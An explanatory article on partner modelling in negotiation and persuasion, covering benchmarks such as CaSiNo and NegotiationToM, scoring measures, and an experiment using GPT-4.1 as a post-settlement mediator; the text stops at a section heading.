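# Partner modelling in negotiation and persuasion: inferring what the other party wants from dialogue

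## What a partner model contains

A partner model is an estimate, formed during a conversation, of what the other party values, believes and will accept. People form such estimates when they haggle over a used car or try to persuade a relative to see a doctor. Since about 1997, researchers have written negotiating programs that do the same. They usually call the result an "opponent model", although *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) notes that such a model can benefit both sides. The early programs learned almost entirely from the offers they exchanged with other programs. Large language models can also use the rest of the conversation as evidence, because they read and write ordinary prose. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner model as a representation of what the other party "wants,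 knows, and will accept", which each speaker adjusts as the conversation goes on.

In a negotiation, the other party is called the counterpart, and the things the two parties have to settle, such as price or delivery date, are called issues. In persuasion, the persuader tries to change what the persuadee thinks or chooses.

### Two short conversations

Both conversations here are inventions, made up to show what a listener can learn from each line.

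Dana wants to buy a second-hand espresso machine from Omar. She tells him that her café opens on Monday and that she needs the machine by Friday. Omar can infer that the delivery date matters to her, and that she is short of time, which may make her pay more. He answers that Friday suits him and that another buyer has offered £900. If this is true, he has little reason to sell for less. He may be bluffing, so Dana should raise her estimate of his lowest price without treating £900 as certain. She offers £950 if he adds the grinder. People normally accept a deal they proposed, so Omar can infer that £950 for both is within her limit, and that she has a use for the grinder. He replies that she can have the grinder because he doesn't use it, but that he needs £1,000. Dana can infer that he cares much more about the price than about the grinder.

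Lena wants her brother Tom to commute by train instead of driving. Tom says he would like to drive less, but the trains never run on time. He has expressed a wish that favours Lena's proposal and a belief that counts against it. Lena tells him that nine in ten trains on his line were on time last month. Tom says "maybe" and asks how he would fetch his children if the school rang. He has conceded very little. He may still doubt that the trains are punctual, and he is also worried about reaching his children. Lena suggests that he take the train only on the two days when his wife works from home, and Tom says he could try that. He now has an intention, though a narrower one than Lena hoped for, and his answer suggests that the children were the larger obstacle all along.

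### What there is to estimate

The table sets out the main targets, with the first five rows for negotiation and the last five for persuasion.

| Target | Meaning | Usual form of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Ranking of the issues by how much the counterpart cares about each | A ranking, or a probability for every possible ranking |
| Issue weights | How much each issue counts towards the counterpart's satisfaction | Numbers with a fixed total |
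| Reservation value | The worst deal the counterpart would accept rather than walk away | A price or a points score |
| Urgency | How badly the counterpart needs to settle soon | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Stance | The counterpart's manner of bargaining | Conciliatory, neutral or aggressive |
| Beliefs | What the persuadee takes to be true about the proposal | Short statements |
| Desires | How far the persuadee wants what the persuader proposes | Positive, mixed or negative |
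| Concerns | What matters to the persuadee and an argument can raise or answer, such as cost or health | A list of open worries |
| Intentions | What the persuadee means to do | A plan, or one of a set of categories |
| Resistance | How and why the persuadee pushes back | One of a set of categories |

Issue weights are easy to confuse with a priority order, which keeps the ranking of the weights but not their sizes. Most work on automated negotiation assumes that the value of a deal to a party is a weighted sum over the issues, u = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ, where eᵢ measures how well the deal serves the party on issue i and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. The sizes of the weights can matter a lot. A counterpart with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be indifferent between winning everything on the first issue and winning everything on the other two. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the priority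 order is the same, but the counterpart would give up both lesser issues to win everything on the first.

How detailed the model must be depends on its use. In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues ordered models by detail. The simplest is a set of offers the counterpart would probably accept, followed by a probability of acceptance for every possible deal, a ranking of all deals, and finally a full set of weights and values. A negotiator needs at least the ranking to find deals that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. The survey found that programs written up to 2014 learned only four things about an opponent: its preferences, its deadline, its rule for accepting offers and its strategy for making them.

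What a partner model has to infer depends on the kind of bargaining, as two benchmarks from 2026 show. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models haggle over a single price with a simulated buyer or seller. Price is the only issue, so the simulator's hidden type has no ranking of issues and consists of a reservation value, an urgency and a stance, which the language model has to infer from prices and messages. A buyer gains its reservation price minus the agreed price, and a seller gains the agreed price minus its own reservation price, so a deal can suit both only if the buyer's reservation price is at or above the seller's. Li and colleagues use five issues and ask for the counterpart's top priority, full ranking of the issues and reservation value.

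They also ask which issue is compatible, meaning that both parties want the same outcome on it. A ranking alone would not show this, because two parties who both put the delivery date first may want opposite dates or the same one. If they want the same date, they may never find out, because people tend to assume that a counterpart's interests oppose their own.

The targets are less settled for persuasion. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) annotates desire as 1, 0 or −1 and beliefs as short summaries that cover the persuadee's concerns, assumptions and evaluations. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a division of resistance into contesting, empowerment, biased processing and avoidance. A persuadee who attacks the source of a message is contesting it, while one who restates a personal preference against the claim is using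 empowerment. This distinction is useful because better evidence might persuade someone who doubts the source but would probably have no effect on someone who, for example, simply likes driving.

### The multi-issue bargaining task

Much of the research on inferring priorities from dialogue uses one simple game, called the multi-issue bargaining task. Two people divide a stock of several kinds of item, and each earns points for what they take, based on their own private values for the items. The game is useful because the experimenter assigns these values and so knows each player's true priorities.

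The best-known version with realistic talk is *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 1,030 written negotiations between 846 American crowd workers. Two players, as campsite neighbours, divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each player privately receives a random priority order for the three items. A package of the top item is worth 5 points, the middle item 4 and the bottom item 3, so all nine packages are worth 36. Modelling the counterpart's preferences therefore means identifying which of six possible orders they were given. Because the point values are the same for everybody, a player who knows the other's order can calculate exactly what any deal is worth to them. The reservation value is also known, since a player who walks away receives the equivalent of 5 points, less than any two packages are worth.

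Before starting, the players watched a training video and drew on their own camping experience to think of reasons for their priorities. They also earned a bonus for every point. The dialogues average 11.6 messages and contain small talk, appeals to fairness and stories about children who need feeding. Players' remarks can mislead a listener about their priorities. In the sample dialogue that Chawla and colleagues print, one player's true order is food, firewood, water. Asked for a preference, this player begins with firewood because "we like to have bigger fires", and later calls water "a little important". A listener who relied on the first remark would have wrongly ranked firewood first. The two agreed that this player would get all the firewood and two packages of food, scoring 22 points, while the other took the rest and scored 19.

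Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022) turned this collection into a prediction task in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*. A program reads the dialogue up to the counterpart's k-th message and predicts the counterpart's priority order, for different values of k. Predicting from a partial dialogue is useful because a negotiator needs the estimate before the negotiation ends. The counterpart may state a need explicitly, as in "We need water", but inferring one can also require knowledge of the world. "We like to go on runs" points to water only for a reader who knows that runners get thirsty.

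An older collection, from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), lacks nearly all of this. It contains 5,808 dialogues in which two crowd workers divided five to seven books, hats and balls. The full pool is worth 10 to each player, and an item may be worth nothing to one of them. In one game with a book, a hat and three balls, one player valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2, while the other valued them at 6, 4 and 0. The hidden state is therefore richer than in CaSiNo, because ranking the items correctly would not reveal how much each is worth.

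The talk, however, is much poorer. Messages average under eight words, and most are offers such as "i want the ball and 2 books". Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to the items, which come without any story, so negotiators have no reason to give for needing a hat. Deal-or-No-Deal is therefore a fair test of inferring what people want from their offers, but a weak test of inferring it from anything else they say. The 2022 study used the dialogues as extra training data on offers, replacing the books, hats and balls with food, water and firewood.

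### Where the model sits in a negotiating agent

A negotiating agent has to infer from the dialogue what the counterpart wants, then use that estimate to choose a move. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, separate these jobs in an agent for the CaSiNo game. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first scores how well the dialogue so far fits each of the six priority orders. A separate routine uses the scores to update the posterior, which is the probability of each order given the evidence so far. The agent then rates each of the 64 ways of dividing the packages by its value to the agent and its expected value to the counterpart. Finally, it chooses whether to accept, reject and counter, submit a deal, walk away or send a message without an offer. Cui and Lin also trained a second language model to imitate the whole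 procedure. This model writes out the six probabilities, the chosen move and the message together, so an observer can check at every turn what the agent thought the counterpart wanted. They acknowledge that using six orders is a deliberate simplification and that human preferences are not generally so neat.

The separation is older than language models. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, separated agents from the 2010 to 2012 negotiation competitions into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition. When an offer arrives, the agent updates its opponent model. The bidding strategy then collects several possible counter-offers that are about equally good for the agent and uses the opponent model to choose among them. Finally, the acceptance condition compares the opponent's offer with the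 chosen counter-offer. These agents exchanged offers without words, so they needed no step for interpreting or phrasing language. Separating the parts is still useful, because an agent may predict its opponent's preferences well but do badly by conceding too fast, and its final score would not show which part was at fault.

Many systems have no such parts. The neural networks that Lewis and colleagues trained in 2017 generated each message directly from the conversation, with no separate component for the other side's values. Current chatbots can negotiate the same way. The transcript cannot show whether such a system contains a partner model or only produces plausible next lines, which is why Li and colleagues ask their agents directly about the counterpart.

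### Belief, desire and intention

Partner modelling relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain, predict or influence what people do by reasoning about their beliefs and desires. Researchers who test it in dialogue mostly borrow three terms from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work. A belief is something a person takes to be true, and it can be mistaken. A desire is a state that moves a person to act, and it can go unfulfilled but cannot be false. An intention is a commitment to do something, based on the person's beliefs and desires. Tom's view of the trains is a belief, his wish to drive less is a desire, and his plan for two days a week is an intention.

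"Desire", "belief" and "intention" have slightly different meanings in different datasets. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Jiayang and colleagues, 2024) applies them to the CaSiNo dialogues, where a desire is a player's own priority order, a belief is what one player thinks the other's order is, and an intention is the purpose of a particular message, such as building rapport or describing a need. In *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a belief is likewise one party's view of the other's attitude, but in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* it is the persuadee's own view of the proposal. A program's accuracy on "belief" in one dataset is therefore not comparable with its accuracy in another.

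Chan and colleagues also distinguished the priority order assigned to a player at the start from the order the player has expressed so far. During the opening pleasantries, a program can correctly answer that the player has expressed no order yet, but if it has to name the assigned order, it can only guess.

### A fixed target and a moving one

Negotiation research usually treats the counterpart's preferences as fixed for the length of one encounter. CaSiNo does so by design, though it acknowledges that preferences change during the talks in some real settings. Even when preferences are fixed, a player's estimate of them can change. In a dialogue that Chan and colleagues annotate, one player first believes that the other wants food most, but a round later, after hearing a new proposal, believes that the other wants firewood most. Every message in such a game is evidence about the same hidden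 preference ranking, so early remarks remain useful throughout the negotiation.

A persuader tries to change what the partner model describes. Yu and colleagues say the main difference between the two roles is that the persuader wants the same thing throughout, while the persuadee's wishes shift under pressure. In their example, Bob invites Alice on a tour of a botanical garden when she would rather go shopping. Over three exchanges, the labels for her willingness go from unlikely to neutral and back to unlikely. Alice's reply to each argument shows how far it worked, but the next argument may change her willingness again, so her reply to the second may no longer reflect it after the third.

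The scheme in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* infers desire from the persuadee's latest message alone, but keeps every negative belief until something in the conversation resolves it. Under that rule, Tom's doubt about punctuality stays in the model after his "maybe", even though he never mentions it again.

The available dialogues may make people's changes of mind look more regular than they are. Yu and colleagues built their test on dialogues in which the persuadee starts out with a different wish and ends by agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it. A program could do fairly well on this test by assuming that people eventually come round, but that is a poor assumption when people are free to refuse.

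## What an accurate model is worth

A negotiator who knows the counterpart's priorities can find trades that leave both sides better off. In CaSiNo, the campsite game, the gain can be measured in points. Suppose A values each package of food at 5 points, water at 4 and firewood at 3, while B values firewood at 5, water at 4 and food at 3. They agree on a near-even split, which gives A 17 points and B 21. A could offer its one package of firewood for B's one package of food. Each would give up 3 points and gain 5. In the last row of the table, B instead gives A a package of water and gets nothing in return.

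| Deal | A gets | B gets | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-even split | 2 food, 1 water, 1 firewood | 1 food, 2 water, 2 firewood | 17 | 21 | 38 |
| After the swap | 3 food, 1 water | 2 water, 3 firewood | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| After B also hands over a water | 3 food, 2 water | 1 water, 3 firewood | 23 | 19 | 42 |

No deal between these two can total more than 42, because A already has all the food, B has all the firewood, and water is worth the same to both. If B had shared A's priorities, each package would have been worth the same to both players, so every possible deal would have totalled 36.

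Integrative potential is how much both sides can gain by trading issues they value differently. Chawla and colleagues grade it in CaSiNo as low, medium or high when the best possible total is 36, 39 or 42, respectively. However A ranks the issues, one of B's six possible rankings gives 36, two give 39 and three give 42. Since the rankings are random, about half of all pairs could reach 42.

Six extra points on 36 is a modest gain, because the values 5, 4 and 3 are close together. The gain can be much larger, as in the Deal-or-No-Deal game described earlier, with a book, a hat and three balls, where one player had no use for the balls. If that player takes the book and the hat and the other takes the balls, they score 10 and 6, for a total of 16, whereas two players with identical values could only have shared 10 points.

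A will miss the swap if it assumes that B has the same priorities. A will then think that B would be giving up a 5-point package for a 3-point one, so it will expect a refusal and never ask. If B makes the same mistake, it won't ask either. In a game about dividing things up, assuming that the other side has identical priorities means assuming that its interests are completely opposed to one's own.

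### The assumption of opposed interests

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise during the talks, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. When Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, asked executives why they had missed good trades in a simulated negotiation, they said they hadn't known such trades were possible.

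The starting assumption seems to do less harm than failing to drop it. In a companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) report that negotiators' biases before the talks did not predict their results, but biases that emerged in the first five minutes did. This suggests that a partner model's poor initial guess matters little as long as the model can correct it during the opening exchanges. The finding doesn't show how much of the better result comes from accuracy itself, since a pair who talk openly might both learn more and trade more.

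The CaSiNo players also found some of the available gain. Chawla and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425 between a pair's integrative potential and the points the two scored together. The correlation would have been absent if players had ignored each other's priorities when dividing the packages, and perfect if every pair had found the best total. A training video had advised the players to discuss preferences, so people without that advice may do worse.

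Negotiators make a related mistake on compatible issues, where both sides want the same thing. In Bazerman's example, a company wants more staff training for flexibility and its employees want it for job security, but they settle for less than either wanted. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such failures. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports the review's overall finding that when both parties preferred the same outcome on an issue, they missed it in one agreement in five.

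One simulation that Bazerman describes suggests a similar rate. Leigh Thompson, a co-author of the review, gave pairs eight issues to settle. Both sides wanted the same outcome on two of them, but 39% of pairs missed that outcome on at least one. If the misses were independent and equally likely on both issues, the rate would be about 22% per issue. Even in pairs that reached the shared outcomes, negotiators often believed they had beaten the other side.

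Thompson and Hastie found that failing to see that priorities differ and overlooking a wish that both sides share appear to be unrelated errors. A negotiator who avoids one may still make the other, which is a good reason to test a partner model separately on compatible issues, as Li and colleagues do. But an accurate model doesn't guarantee a good deal. Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible.

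### Creating value, claiming it and avoiding impossible deals

Creating value means raising the total, as A and B did with their swap. Claiming value means taking a larger share of the total, as A did with the extra package of water. Knowing B's priorities helps A do both, because A then knows which trade to offer and which lie to tell.

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) works out how a selfish negotiator could lie to get the most from a deal that still looks fair. The answer, the "fixed-pie lie", is to pretend to have the same priorities as the counterpart. In the campsite game, A would tell B that firewood matters most to A and food least. A would then offer B all the firewood and one package of water, and keep all the food and two packages of water. A appears to get 17 points to B's 19, so the offer even looks generous, but A actually gets 23. If B had known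 A's real priorities, B would have had as good a claim as A to the third package of water, so the lie may be worth 4 points to A.

The lie is easy to believe because it confirms what most people already expect. Gratch and colleagues cite a proof that it is the best available lie when the liar knows the counterpart's ranking, each side's values depend only on its ranking, and every issue has the same number of units to divide. In their own calculations for all 14,400 combinations of rankings that two parties can hold over five issues, the lie never left the liar worse off than honesty would have. When the parties can divide each issue as finely as they like, the victim always gets half of the smaller, apparent total, and the liar keeps whatever the trade has added.

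They then tested the lie on 75 online participants, who read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and imagined themselves in it. Everyone received the same offer, and 88% accepted it when the opponent had falsely claimed to share their preferences. Acceptance fell to 58% when the opponent had been honest, because participants could see that the opponent was keeping most of the gain. The percentages are rough, since each group had only about 25 people and nobody was bargaining for real fruit. But the difference was large, and participants also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.73 out of 5 against 2.81.

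A counterpart who fears this kind of treatment has a reason to say little. According to Yang and Nyarko, both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the party who discloses risks exploitation. Each may therefore stay quiet, even though both would prefer the deal that openness would allow. Silence can also make the other side less likely to accept an offer. In a third version of the fruit dialogue, where the opponent asked questions and revealed nothing in return, only 56% of participants accepted the offer.

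The same difficulty affects the third use of a partner model, recognising when no deal is possible. If a buyer's limit is below the seller's, working this out early lets them bring in another issue or look elsewhere sooner. But a seller who knows the buyer's limit also knows how far to push, so buyers tend to understate what they would pay and sellers to overstate what they need. CaSiNo is a poor test of this use because almost any division is better than walking away.

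Early negotiating programs did not always gain from modelling the opponent. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues report in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* that the top three programs in both the 2010 and the 2011 negotiation competitions did not model the opponent, yet beat programs that did. Baarslag and colleagues offer two explanations. A poor model may keep suggesting offers that the opponent dislikes, which can be worse than having no model. Building the model also takes computing time, which leaves less time to explore other offers before the deadline.

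### An intermediary after the deal

In 1985 the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa proposed a procedure, the post-settlement settlement, that gives people less reason to hide what they want. The parties first reach a deal in the usual way. A third party then talks to each of them separately and suggests a better deal, which replaces the first only if both accept it.

The timing of disclosure matters. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. She will hide her deadline until the price is settled, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Afterwards she can mention it safely, and the seller may want a quick sale too. They also cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang, in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Before the auction, when recommending that location could drive down the price,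 42% of bidders did so. Afterwards, 94% of the winning suppliers recommended it.

Yang and Nyarko ran their own experiment in January 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the third party. They recruited 344 American adults online and paired them to negotiate by text chat. In each pair, one played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other a small business owner who wanted it. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, which depended on how good the final agreement was for them, including any terms besides the price. Both could earn a high bonus.

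After each pair in the treatment group had agreed a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each party privately for three minutes. It had read their negotiation but not their confidential instructions, though participants could paste in whatever they liked. A second GPT-4.1 agent read the deal and both interviews, then wrote a replacement deal. Pairs in the control group kept their original deal.

Both parties accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one party accepted, and in one pair neither did. On a 7-point scale, participants in the treatment group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64, against 4.90 in the control group, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). The treatment group also rated the agreement as fairer (5.55 against 4.84) and was more satisfied with the process, but did not find the agreement significantly clearer.

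The replacements kept the original price in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. They added terms other than price. Seventy specified the timing of the sale or the payment, 65 covered the transfer and its fees, and 33 gave assurances about the domain or included related assets. Only 12 of the 75 deals that participants in the treatment group had originally made contained anything besides a price, as did 8 of the 83 in the control group.

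Yang and Nyarko conclude from the adoption rate that GPT-4.1 routinely found agreements that made at least one side better off and neither worse off. The evidence is indirect, because nobody measured what each deal was worth to each party. The bonus gave participants a reason to reject a worse deal, but accepting was easy when the price stayed the same, and a clause about who pays the transfer fee may be worth very little. The fruit experiment shows how far acceptance can depend on appearances, since the offer was identical every time.

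Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for points. Among the CaSiNo players, Chawla and colleagues found a correlation of 0.376 between a player's points and their satisfaction, so points accounted for about 14% of the variation in satisfaction. Some players who scored badly were satisfied because they thought the other side's arguments were justified.

The control group also had no interview. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that participants may have been happier because somebody had asked them what they wanted, or because they had heard that the new proposal was a "win-win". A proposal may also appeal more when it comes from a neutral party. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. When they believed it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured his side. When they believed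 it came from President Reagan, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union.

Earlier trials of post-settlement settlement did score the deals against preferences that the parties had entered as numbers, and the results were much weaker. Yang and Nyarko report that a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues followed 163 pairs whose first deal could have been better for both. Only 52 pairs entered the post-settlement phase, and 21 of the original 163, about one in eight, ended with an improvement. Yang and Nyarko blame the design of the older systems, which relied on preferences stated before the talks and made the parties reopen the negotiation themselves. They may be right, but GPT-4.1's 87% is an acceptance rate and the one in eight is a rate of measured improvement, so we can't tell from these figures how much better GPT-4.1 did.

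The experiment is also a better test of having information than of inferring it. GPT-4.1 could ask both sides directly when they had little reason to mislead it, while a negotiator has to infer the same things from a counterpart who may be hiding them. Yang and Nyarko suggest that future experiments use payoffs that can be scored objectively and give the control group a comparable conversation after the deal.

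## How to score a partner model

A partner model may rank the other party's priorities incorrectly, rank them correctly but with too much confidence, or rank them correctly too late to be useful. Researchers measure these failures separately, and a model that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### The same predictions under six measures

Suppose the counterpart in the campsite game ranks food first, water second and firewood third, with a package of each worth 5, 4 and 3 points. Three invented programs read the same dialogue. The hedger gives a probability of 0.5 to the true order, 0.3 to food-firewood-water and 0.2 to water-food-firewood. The near miss gives a probability of 1 to food-firewood-water, and the reversal gives a probability of 1 to firewood-water-food. The last row of the table shows a program that has learned nothing and gives each of the six orders a probability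 of 1/6. Its first three scores are averages for picking an order at random.

| Prediction | Exact match | Top-1 | NDCG | Squared error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedger | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 0.063 |
| Near miss | 0 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.67 | 0.333 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0.889 | 2.67 | 0.333 |
| Uniform guess | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.945 | 0.67 | 0.139 |

Exact-match accuracy is the share of cases in which the program's most probable ranking of the counterpart's priorities is entirely correct. Chawla and colleagues made it their main measure for CaSiNo. Top-1 accuracy is the share in which the program correctly identifies the counterpart's top item, which is sometimes all a negotiator needs to know.

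Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives partial credit for a ranking that is nearly right. It adds up the true values of the items in the predicted order, with a discount for lower places: r₁ + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4. Dividing by the same sum for the true order gives a score of at most 1. If the items are worth 5, 4 and 3 and the model swaps the last two, the sum is 5 + 3/1.585 + 4/2 = 8.89 out of a possible 9.02, which gives a score of 0.985.

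When the values are as close together as 5, 4 and 3, this formula barely separates good predictions from bad ones. A fully reversed ranking still scores 0.889 out of 1, and random rankings average about 0.94. Chawla and colleagues report between 48 and 50 out of 100 for random rankings, so they must have rescaled their scores, and the textbook formula won't reproduce them. They may have set a reversed ranking to 0 and a perfect one to 100, which would make random rankings average exactly 50, consistent with the figures they report.

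Squared error on issue scores compares points instead of ranks. It is the average, over the three items, of (estimated points − true points)². Under the hedger's probabilities, a package of food has an expected value to the counterpart of 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 points, water 3.9 and firewood 3.3, so the error is (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.05. This measure is the closest to what an agent needs for planning offers, because a deal's expected value to the counterpart depends only on these expected points. The uniform guess, which puts every item at 4 points, has the same error as the near miss, which is certain of a wrong order for the two lesser items.

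The Brier score uses the whole set of probabilities. For six orders it is (1/6) Σ (p − y)², where p is the probability the program gave to an order and y is 1 for the true order and 0 for the other five. A uniform guess scores [(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²]/6 = 5/36, or about 0.139. Full confidence in any wrong order scores (1 + 1)/6 = 0.333, the worst possible result. The normalisation also varies. Cui and Lin divide by six for CaSiNo but by five for Deal-or-No-Deal, which raises the uniform guess's score to 0.167. Readers therefore need the uniform guess's score to interpret a Brier score.

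These five measures describe a single moment in the dialogue. The k-penalty average covers the counterpart's first five messages and gives the earliest the most weight: (5s₁ + 4s₂ + 3s₃ + 2s₄ + s₅)/15, where sₖ is the score on any of the other measures after message k. A program that finds the right order at the third message and keeps it has an exact-match k-penalty of 6/15, or 0.4. One that is right for two messages and wrong from then on gets 0.6, although it ends with the wrong answer. The drawback is that opening messages are often small talk, and Chawla and colleagues note that accurate prediction isn't feasible in many such cases.

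### Accuracy and calibration

A program is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two programs each name the right order in half of all dialogues and divide the leftover probability evenly among the other five orders, but one always states 50% confidence and the other always states 95%. The first has a Brier score of 0.117 and the second 0.157, which is worse than a uniform guess. A real model, which Cui and Lin trained to predict the order directly, was right on 45% of turns, far above chance, yet its Brier score of 0.163 was also worse than a uniform guess.

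Calibration alone isn't enough either. A uniform guess is perfectly calibrated, since each order is right one time in six, but it is useless. To get a low Brier score, a program must both discriminate between the orders and be well calibrated.

Accuracy matters more when a mistake is easy to recover from. A CaSiNo player can propose a swap and try another if it is refused, so acting on the most probable order is reasonable. Calibration matters more when a move is hard to take back, or when the player could ask more questions instead. Suppose a final offer would gain 4 points if the estimated order is right and lose 12 if it is wrong, because the counterpart would walk away. The offer is worth making only if the order has more than a 75% chance of being right. The program that always outputs 95% confidence would make the offer every time and lose 4 points on average, while the program that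 outputs 50% would ask another question first.

### NegotiationToM and PersuasiveToM

For NegotiationToM, Chan and colleagues wrote about 13,800 questions on 395 CaSiNo dialogues. At each round, a language model has to give the preference order a player has expressed so far and that player's belief about the other's order, or answer "Not Given" if the players haven't said enough. Five graduate students supplied these labels, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed least on the middle item. Chan and colleagues derived the intention labels from CaSiNo's strategy labels, for example by converting "small talk" to an intention to build rapport.

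Yu and colleagues built PersuasiveToM from 525 DailyPersuasion dialogues, which language models had written. Its questions cover each party's desires, beliefs and intentions, and the persuader's next strategy. For beliefs, the team adapted DailyPersuasion's descriptions of tone. Three graduate students labelled the persuadee's desires and the persuader's intentions in 25 dialogues, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the rest using those as examples. In a check on 100 dialogues, agreement was 0.76 for desires and 0.78 for intentions.

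The table gives the best model result for each kind of question, with or without step-by-step reasoning. In both studies, three computer science graduate students provided the human scores.

| Question | Best model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiator's expressed order | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 63% | 91% |
| Negotiator's belief about the other's order | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 58% | 91% |
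| Negotiator's intention | Claude 2.1 (2023) | 40% | 84% |
| Persuader's desire | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 99% | 100% |
| Persuadee's desire | InternLM-2.5-7B (2024) | 71% | 85% |
| Persuadee's belief | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 84% | 88% |
| Persuader's intention | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 46% | 78% |
| Persuader's next strategy | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 77% | 87% |

In the negotiation scores, an order counts as correct only if all three items match exactly. Because one message can have several purposes, a negotiator's intention is scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that the model found.

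In NegotiationToM, models often named an item when the right answer was "Not Given". Scores also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. GPT-4 correctly identified the order of preference players had expressed 63% of the time when one question covered all three items, 40% when Chan and colleagues asked about each item separately, and 20% when they asked for a ranking. When asked about each item separately, it sometimes answered that water came first and food last but that there was no information about the middle item, even though only firewood was left. A low score on such a test can therefore result from failing at simple deduction as well as from misunderstanding the player.

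Chan and colleagues also counted the dialogues in which a model got every answer right. For players' orders, GPT-4 did this in 18% of dialogues and people did it in 75%. If GPT-4's errors had been scattered randomly, its 63% accuracy over about six rounds per dialogue would have left only about 6% of dialogues without a mistake, so the errors were concentrated in some dialogues.

In persuasion, the persuader's desire was easy to infer because it never changes, but the persuadee's was hard, especially mid-dialogue, when the persuadee is wavering. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the persuadee's desire from 50% to 69%, but the share of dialogues it got entirely right fell from 19% to 7%, which can happen if the remaining errors were spread over more dialogues. An agent that has to follow one persuadee from beginning to end might therefore do worse with step-by-step reasoning,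 despite the higher accuracy.

Models also tended to classify the persuader's intention as offering benefits or concessions. Yu and colleagues suspect that training models to be polite and safe causes this. Some labels are debatable, however. In one of their examples, Bob praises Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. The labelled intention is to make the trip feel unique or scarce, so GPT-4o's answer that he is offering benefits counts as an error, though many readers would probably accept either.

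### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. In *XToM* (2025), which adapts NegotiationToM to other languages, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 85% of belief questions correctly in Chinese, 88% in German and 89% in French. *XToM*'s questions differ from the originals, so the rise from GPT-4's 58% does not measure progress.

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on human conversations from counselling, emotional support and Persuasion for Good, a dataset where one person urges another to give to charity. In each question, the model chooses among four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. GPT-4o wrote the options, and 22 human verifiers checked them. On the persuasion dialogues, GPT-5 chose correctly 95% of the time and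 Gemini 3 Pro 99%. DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, also reached 99%, so the test may be too easy to separate strong models. Choosing one of four descriptions is also easier than producing a full ranking.

The human baseline in that study is hard to use. Three crowd workers scored between 24% and 32%, roughly chance level. The verifiers agreed closely on the same kind of question, so the crowd workers' scores probably reflect inattention more than people's ability to read a conversation.

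Yadav and colleagues then gave the models the list of mental states without the dialogue and asked which of four continuations had followed. GPT-5 fell to 17% on the persuasion dialogues, below the 25% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 87%. A professional counsellor got all 20 sampled counselling items right. The result shows that naming a mental state and predicting behaviour from it can be separate abilities. But the wrong continuations closely resembled the right one, and scores rose steadily as the researchers restored the dialogue. An agent in a real conversation would have that dialogue, so GPT-5 would predict a partner's next move better than its score suggests.

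Models look less capable when the answers are open-ended. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Qwen3-8B, a small model trained for the task, beat GPT-5 by 1.2% on desires, which have three possible labels, but by 22.8% on beliefs, which require a short summary. Some of its lead on beliefs may come from learning how they are worded in the dataset.

### Where the truth comes from

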